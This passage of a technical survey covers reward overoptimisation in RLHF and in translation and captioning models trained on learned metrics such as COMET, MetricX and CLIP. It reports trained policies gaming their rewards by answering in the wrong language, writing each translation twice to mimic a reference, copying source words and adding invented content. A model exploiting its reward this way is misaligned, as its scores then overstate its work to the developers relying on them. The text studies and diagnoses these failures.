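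Early stopping takes less computation than a penalty, but developers need a way to tell when quality has peaked. They cannot use the proxy reward, because it keeps rising after that point. They can ask people to rate outputs at intervals, but this works only if the raters can recognise a decline. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the raters' approval would have been a reason to continue training.

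A fixed KL limit isn't a reliable stopping rule either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a KL penalty with an alternative that rewards varied output without a reference model. Training with a well-tuned penalty remained stable. Under the alternative, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised at a KL divergence where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

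*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with imperfect automatic checkers, points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In an example from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back towards the starting model's worse mix of answers.

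### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can also exploit a reward while staying close to the initial policy in KL divergence, if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

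Suppose one output in a million is of average quality but has a proxy score 1,000 points too high. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, so a penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.008 points. If errors of a million points occur once in a trillion outputs, producing them once in 100,000 outputs gives the same 10-point gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. As the errors become larger and rarer in this way, the penalty can approach zero while the gain stays the same and true quality doesn't improve. If the rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would need a KL divergence of at least 50.

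Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. But real errors are probably not independent of quality, since a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest mistakes on a particular kind of text.

They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found scores that mostly resembled a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The extreme failure has been proven possible, but these two reward models showed no clear sign of it. A reward from another source could have heavier tails.

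Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. One member of the family is

D₂ = log Σ π(y | x)² / π_start(y | x), summed over all possible outputs y

In both versions of the example, D₂ is about 4.6, so the policy can no longer avoid the penalty by exploiting rarer errors. Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on rewards they had made heavy-tailed and on rewards with flaws tied to particular tokens. In both cases, the stronger penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. Because the researchers created these flaws themselves, the tests show that the method works against the problem it was designed for, but they don't measure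 how often that problem occurs.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. This steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, for which the proxy reward should be more accurate. The method reduced reward hacking in experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and a language model as judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes a weakness in the theory, which links such policies to an accurate reward only under assumptions such as continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed set of tokens.

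### Fresh judgements

Collecting new judgements during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, can also delay overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Using k stages instead of one adds a benefit of b·d·log k. Four stages add about 1.39 × b·d, and doubling that gain takes sixteen. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. A survey of later work, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings less benefit each time.

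The choice of outputs to label also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much a policy loses by training on a proxy instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ (1/(2β)) × C × V

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the loss includes the penalty. V is the variance of the proxy's error on the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. C is the largest factor by which optimising the proxy, the true reward or any mixture of the two makes any output more common than it is in that distribution. If optimisation raises an output's frequency from one in 10,000 labelled texts to one in ten of the policy's outputs, C is at least 1,000. When C is that large, the guarantee can be poor even if the reward model is accurate. If the policy now produces an output that the labelled data could never have included, there is no guarantee at all. This was roughly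 the case for the captioning model that learned to write empty captions.

Labelling the current policy's outputs reduces this mismatch, which supports collecting judgements during training, but it cannot correct the labellers' own errors. If hurried labellers accept a well-argued falsehood, new judgements will contain the same mistake, and the reward model will learn it more reliably as more of them are added.

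Overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is trained on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as DPO, which adjust the policy directly from people's choices. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

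### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models can score the same output, and training can use their average or a more conservative score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

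On Reddit summaries, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the supervised model's summary in 85.3% of cases, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those data, also favoured the ensembles but showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

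Some habits persisted with every ensemble of reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summarisation models trained on preferences produced summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the source text. All five reward models gave these features higher scores, so averaging the scores could not reveal a mistake.

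The noise example shows why. With a single proxy, half of any score's excess over the average is error. Averaging five proxies with independent errors reduces that share to about 17%. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all five, the share is still 37.5%, and even an unlimited number of proxies leaves 33%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the policy converges on the one that the members' average reward would produce, so any bias they share remains.

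*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an earlier study, reported more encouraging results. In its experiments, cautious scoring with an ensemble eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-N, and for PPO when combined with a suitable KL penalty. It used a synthetic gold judge, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data. A synthetic judge may not reproduce the habits people share, such as a liking for longer summaries, which lead all the reward models to learn the same error.

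### Length corrections

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may subtract a penalty for length or compare outputs of similar length. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length only in the evaluation, so their results don't show whether penalising length during training would have produced better summaries.

The right correction also depends on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A length penalty would have made this worse. A length bonus can also fail. The visual-reasoning study added one because its model was leaving out its reasoning, and some outputs then received the bonus for repeating empty reasoning and answer tags.

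## Translation and captioning models trained on learned metrics

Recent translation models train mainly on scores from learned metrics, which are neural networks that predict human ratings, and from large language models used as judges. Unlike BLEU scores, these can be high for a good paraphrase. But training on them has produced translations in the wrong language, invented sentences and vague paraphrases, so developers have combined several rewards.

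### How a network scores a translation

COMET scores a translation using the source sentence and a reference translation. A language model pretrained on many languages turns each of the three texts into a vector, and a small network turns the vectors into one score. Training adjusts both the language model and the network to bring the scores close to human ratings of translations.

Quality estimation does the same without a reference. COMETKiwi takes only the source and the translation. MetricX works with or without a reference and predicts error points, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. The scale comes from MQM, a scheme in which professional translators mark each error and its severity. With the usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" would get 6 points, for one error of each kind. XCOMET also marks where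 the errors are, so training can penalise particular words.

Rewards that don't need reference translations have a large practical advantage, because untranslated source text is far more plentiful than text with a translation. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) compared BLEU, COMET and a reference-free version of COMET as rewards, and also used quality estimation to filter the training data.

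A general language model can also score translations when prompted. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) introduced GEMBA, a set of prompts for doing this with GPT models. On WMT's 2022 test data for three language pairs, GEMBA's scores agreed with professional ratings better than the other metrics did.

### The reward for Hunyuan-MT

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters that translates between 33 languages. After supervised training, Tencent trained it with GRPO and a four-part reward.

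The first two parts measure general quality. One is the XCOMET-XXL score, and the other is a score from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, with prompts adapted from GEMBA. The third part measures terminology. A word-alignment tool picks out key terms, and the reward rises with the share of them that the translation and the reference have in common. Tencent added this part because XCOMET mostly reflects overall similarity of meaning and can miss a wrong technical term. The fourth part penalizes repetition, because the model's outputs tended to become repetitive late in training, which could make the run collapse.

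Tencent also trained a second model, Chimera, to read six translations by the first model and write a better one. Chimera's reward left out the terminology part. On Flores-200, a test set covering many languages, it raised the average XCOMET score by 2.3%.

On another test set, WMT24++, the first model scored 0.859 on XCOMET-XXL, compared with 0.825 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but XCOMET-XXL was part of the first model's reward. For translation between Mandarin and four minority languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, Hunyuan-MT led Gemini by 0.608 to 0.581 on XCOMET-XXL but trailed it by 0.416 to 0.542 on COMETKiwi. COMETKiwi was not a neutral test either, because Tencent had used it to select training data. Learned metrics are also less reliable for languages with little data, so these scores don't establish which system translates the minority languages better.

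### Holes in quality estimation

A metric that doesn't use a reference translation can give a good score to output in the wrong language. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for an English sentence about gymnastics safety that was supposed to be translated into Chinese. The paper reports MetricX scores as negative numbers, from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored best, at −2.05.

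The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual model, with MetricX as the only reward. This raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%.

In a preliminary run, a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX receives the source, the translation and any reference joined into one text, so the second copy looked like a reference that matched the translation perfectly. Larger models did not learn to do this.

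Liu and colleagues fixed the reward with two checks and called the resulting method WALAR. If a language detector finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

MetricX score + 20 × F

F = 2 × (aligned word pairs) / (source words + output words)

An aligned pair is a source word and an output word with similar meanings in context. If a ten-word sentence becomes a ten-word translation and every word is aligned, F is 1. Adding five invented words lowers F to 0.8, a penalty of 4 points. Leaving out four words instead lowers it to 0.75, a penalty of 5 points. These penalties are large, given that the MetricX scores of the three faulty gymnastics outputs differed by only about one point.

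The policy could also exploit the alignment check by mixing languages, because a source word copied without translation aligns perfectly with itself. WALAR therefore uses a second detector to find and remove such words before it calculates F.

The table shows the effect of each check on translations from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words and is used for multilingual tests. In the XCOMET column, any output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score. The last two columns come from a separate count of errors.

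| Reward | spBLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| MetricX and both checks | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65.2 |

The references averaged 62.0 tokens, and only the full reward brought the output close to that length. With the language check alone, XCOMET rose but spBLEU fell below the starting model's score, largely because the model added material. A developer who looked only at XCOMET would have chosen that version.

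Liu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and used these translations for supervised training. Over 1,414 language directions, this raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while reinforcement learning raised it to 19.49. The difference between the two methods was larger on XCOMET, where supervised training raised the score from 64.97 to 67.27 and reinforcement learning raised it to 71.34. However, XCOMET resembles the MetricX part of the reward, so spBLEU is probably a more reliable measure of the benefit.

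### Adding BLEU to the reward

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason before translating and saw a similar split between metrics. When they used only COMET or COMETKiwi as the reward, the learned score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They report that the model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

Adding BLEU to COMET with equal weight solved this problem. For example, a vague paraphrase might score 0.88 on COMET and 0.10 on BLEU, while a more precise translation scores 0.86 and 0.40. The paraphrase scores slightly higher on COMET alone, but the precise translation has the higher sum, 1.26 to 0.98. Both metrics rose during training with the combined reward. However, adding BLEU also brings back the need for references and some of BLEU's bias towards literal translation.

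Rewarding a model's translation does little to control the reasoning that precedes it. When Ye and colleagues skipped supervised training on examples of reasoning, three stock sentences made up about 73% of the model's reasoning for Chinese-to-English translation. The most common was a plan to identify the key phrases and construct a coherent English sentence. The final method therefore began with supervised training on about 7,000 reasoning examples, and its reward included a penalty for repeated runs of 20 tokens.

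The final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.27 for quality on eight kinds of text, against 66.05 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 65.40 for DeepSeek-R1. The quality score was the average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi. Training directly optimised BLEU and COMET, and COMETKiwi is closely related to COMET, so the 0.22-point lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of better translation.

### Retraining the reward model

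Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on subtitles from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, where speech is informal and often fragmentary. They first trained a reward model to tell translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model identified the better translation 99.5% of the time.

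Training Qwen against this reward model nevertheless gave worse results than supervised training on the GPT-4o translations. The reward kept rising, but the policy began adding sentences that were not in the source. According to GPT-4o's scores, the policy first approached the quality of the stronger translations and then fell behind again. The reward model's 99.5% accuracy did not prevent this because it applied only to translations by the original Qwen model.

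RIVAL trains a reward model and a translation policy against each other. The reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the policy's current ones, and the policy then learns to produce translations that the reward model scores higher. In the next round, the reward model trains on the policy's new translations and some from earlier rounds.

On the subtitles, GPT-4o gave the policy an average score of 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third, compared with 3.46 for supervised training. COMETKiwi scores kept rising in the third round, so they would not have shown the decline. GPT-4o was not an independent judge, because its own translations had been the standard for good quality during training.

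To make training more stable, Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score. It learns this from reference translations, but can then score new translations without them. The table shows the effect on English-to-Chinese translation of WMT texts.

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 |
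| RIVAL without BLEU prediction, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| RIVAL with BLEU prediction, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without the BLEU prediction, BLEU fell in the second and third rounds while COMETKiwi rose. Ye and colleagues called this reward hacking, but Li and colleagues interpreted it more favourably, as a sign that the policy was exploring meaning without being tied to the reference's wording.

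A fall in BLEU can come from freer translation, as it did when Freitag, Caswell and Roy rewrote stiff German, or from a loss of content. Someone has to read the translations to find out which. The copied source words that Ye and colleagues reported are clearly a fault.

RIVAL's gains also did not extend to other languages. In English-to-German translation, which was not part of training, the version with BLEU prediction fell from 27.23 to 25.25 BLEU by the third round. Supervised training lowered the score more, to 22.16.

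### Scoring candidates as a group

Tied scores are a problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences between the scores in a group of outputs. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found that language-model judges scoring translations one at a time often gave several of them the same top score. They instead show the judge all the candidates at once and ask it to compare them, rank them and score each one.

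One evaluation measured how often a judge ranked two translations correctly, counting ties. Across six external test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 56.2% when it scored translations separately to 70.1% when it was given them together. Guessing gave 40.0%. The gain was largest on a set of difficult Chinese and English sentences with idioms, slang and technical terms, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. On that set, the judge had to choose between an expert's translation and one from a weaker system, which is probably easier than ranking several outputs of one policy.

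Gemini would be too slow and expensive for a training loop, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, GRRM, to make group comparisons. It reached 64.4%, compared with 60.2% for a large version of COMETKiwi and 62.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same rankings. They then trained the same translation model with different rewards and evaluated the results with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and with BLEURT, another learned metric. The first two columns of scores are for translation from English into seven European languages, and the last is for difficult English-to-Chinese sentences.

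| Reward | BLEURT | Judge's score | Judge's score, difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 57.14 | 65.71 | 74.30 |
| BLEURT | 66.55 | 82.00 | 81.85 |
| COMETKiwi, smaller version | 61.44 | 75.40 | 79.39 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 56.53 | 64.93 | 66.91 |
| Trained judge, separate scores | 27.53 | 8.15 | 46.42 |
| GRRM, group scores | 64.65 | 83.86 | 84.36 |

The judge that scored each translation separately gave the worst results because the policy learned to answer in English when it should have written another language. The Bradley–Terry reward model caused the same problem, but less severely. Both had been trained on Chinese–English translations, as had GRRM. Seeing the candidates together probably helped GRRM, because an English output stands out beside a German one.

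Group scoring can't correct a fault that every candidate shares. If all four outputs are in English instead of the target language, the best of them still gets a positive advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to write English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a relative score can reward the best translation in a uniformly bad group, and suggest adding an absolute standard. WALAR's penalty for the wrong language is one such standard, but with GRPO it gives no signal when every output in a group gets −25.

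### Testing on a related metric

The usual precaution is to train on one metric and test on another. This works better the more their errors differ. COMET, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and BLEURT were trained on similar human ratings and use similar networks, so if one overrates a translation, the others may too.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured this problem without reinforcement learning. They had a translation model write 20 candidates for each sentence and used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. The table compares the chosen translations with the model's greedy output for English to Chinese.

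| Choice of translation | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| Chosen with COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped to choose. COMETKiwi scores rose in both cases, so a developer who chose with COMET and tested with COMETKiwi would have reported an improvement. Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET with human ratings from WMT24 and found that COMET overrated translations chosen in this way. Using either of two language-model judges to choose translations similarly raised that judge's scores and lowered COMET scores.

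The same study found a weaker effect when metrics were used to select training data, as Tencent did with COMETKiwi. Models scored higher on the metric that had selected their data and on closely related metrics, but nearly all metrics rated them above a model trained on randomly chosen data. The researchers expect such indirect uses of a metric to do less harm than using it to choose outputs directly. They did not test reinforcement learning, which is indirect in their terms but can optimize a model toward the metric much more strongly than filtering does.

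They also propose correcting the inflated scores with a small model that learns to predict COMET scores from many other metrics. The model is trained on translations by systems that did not optimise for COMET, and its prediction replaces the COMET score of a system that did optimise for it. The corrected scores ranked systems and single translations more accurately in most of the language pairs tested, but the method depends on the other metrics being less biased.

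The 2025 WMT competition was a large practical test. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three learned metrics with scores from two language-model judges, weighting all five equally. They warned that some entrants had optimised for these metrics and some had used the judges' method, GEMBA, as a reward. Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in nearly every language pair. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in two of those pairs.

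| Measure | Arabic (Egypt): Tencent | Arabic (Egypt): Gemini | Czech: Tencent | Czech: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX (0 is best) | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

Tencent scored higher than Gemini on all three learned metrics but lower with both judges. In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored Gemini almost ten points higher, but the combined ranking still placed Tencent first and Gemini eighth.

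Professional annotators then rated translations for about half of the language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 pairs, and that Tencent's system did considerably worse than the top-rated systems. The learned metrics had overestimated the quality of Tencent's system, but its training had not failed, since it was still the strongest entry in the category for small open models.

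### Reports with human ratings

Some reports on new methods also include human ratings. For WALAR, annotators compared translations from before and after training in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These ratings are better evidence of improvement than XCOMET scores, but they cover two of 1,414 translation directions. The Hunyuan-MT report describes ratings by multilingual experts on a scale from 0 to 4, though its main comparison of systems uses XCOMET-XXL and COMETKiwi. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used COMETKiwi to choose among finished translations, then evaluated the results with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings.

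Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) has the most detailed human evaluation. Google fine-tuned its open Gemma 3 models with supervised training, then with reinforcement learning using five rewards. MetricX scored whole translations without a reference, and a second network marked individual errors. A third, chrF, measured overlap with references that a Gemini model had written. A language-model judge marked phrases that did not sound like a native speaker's, and a general reward model covered other abilities, such as following instructions. The error marks applied to particular tokens, so training could penalise a wrong word more than the rest of the sentence.

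The 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09, with improvements in all 55 language pairs. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.60, which was also better than the original 27-billion-parameter model. The models ranked in the same order on COMET-22, which was not used as a reward.

Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs, on more recent texts. Lower scores are better.

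| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
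| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

People judged the larger TranslateGemma better than the original model in seven language pairs, so most of the improvement was visible to them. The two models were about equal in the two pairs with German as the target, although MetricX errors for English to German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names.

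The 12-billion model scored better than the original 27-billion model on the automatic metrics, but the translators found more errors in its output in seven language pairs and fewer in only two. The different test texts and language pairs may explain part of the disagreement, but inflated metric scores would also produce it. MetricX had been used both to choose the best of 128 machine translations for the training data and as a reward, and COMET-22 is similar enough to share some of its errors. The comparison with Gemma 3 also combines the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the ratings do not show how much the five rewards contributed.

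### Learned rewards for captions

In image captioning, a learned reward can compare the caption with the picture itself. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and accompanying text from the web, turns a picture and a caption into lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the picture. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used this similarity as the reward in self-critical training. The resulting captions were more distinctive than those of a model trained on CIDEr, because a correct detail could raise the reward even if no reference caption mentioned it.

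CLIP is much less sensitive to grammar than to content, and rewarding similarity alone made the captions degenerate into repeated words. The researchers trained CLIP's text network to tell real captions from versions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added this grammar score to the reward. This reduced the problem, and human annotators preferred the resulting captions to those from CIDEr or supervised training.

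*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a caption for being useful in answering questions about the image. A language model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption, and the reward is the share of correct answers. If the caption for a street scene leaves out the colour of a bus, the language model has to guess when answering a question about it. The method produced detailed captions. In an evaluation that also had a language model answer questions from captions, a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way came close to one with 72 billion.

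That evaluation closely resembles the reward, as when a translator trained on COMET is tested on COMETKiwi. The reward also misses errors that the questions don't cover, such as an invented dog in the background. A long list of details is more likely to contain the answers than a short, readable description. Developers also have to filter out questions that a language model can answer from general knowledge, such as the usual colour of a fire engine, because they are a poor test of the caption.
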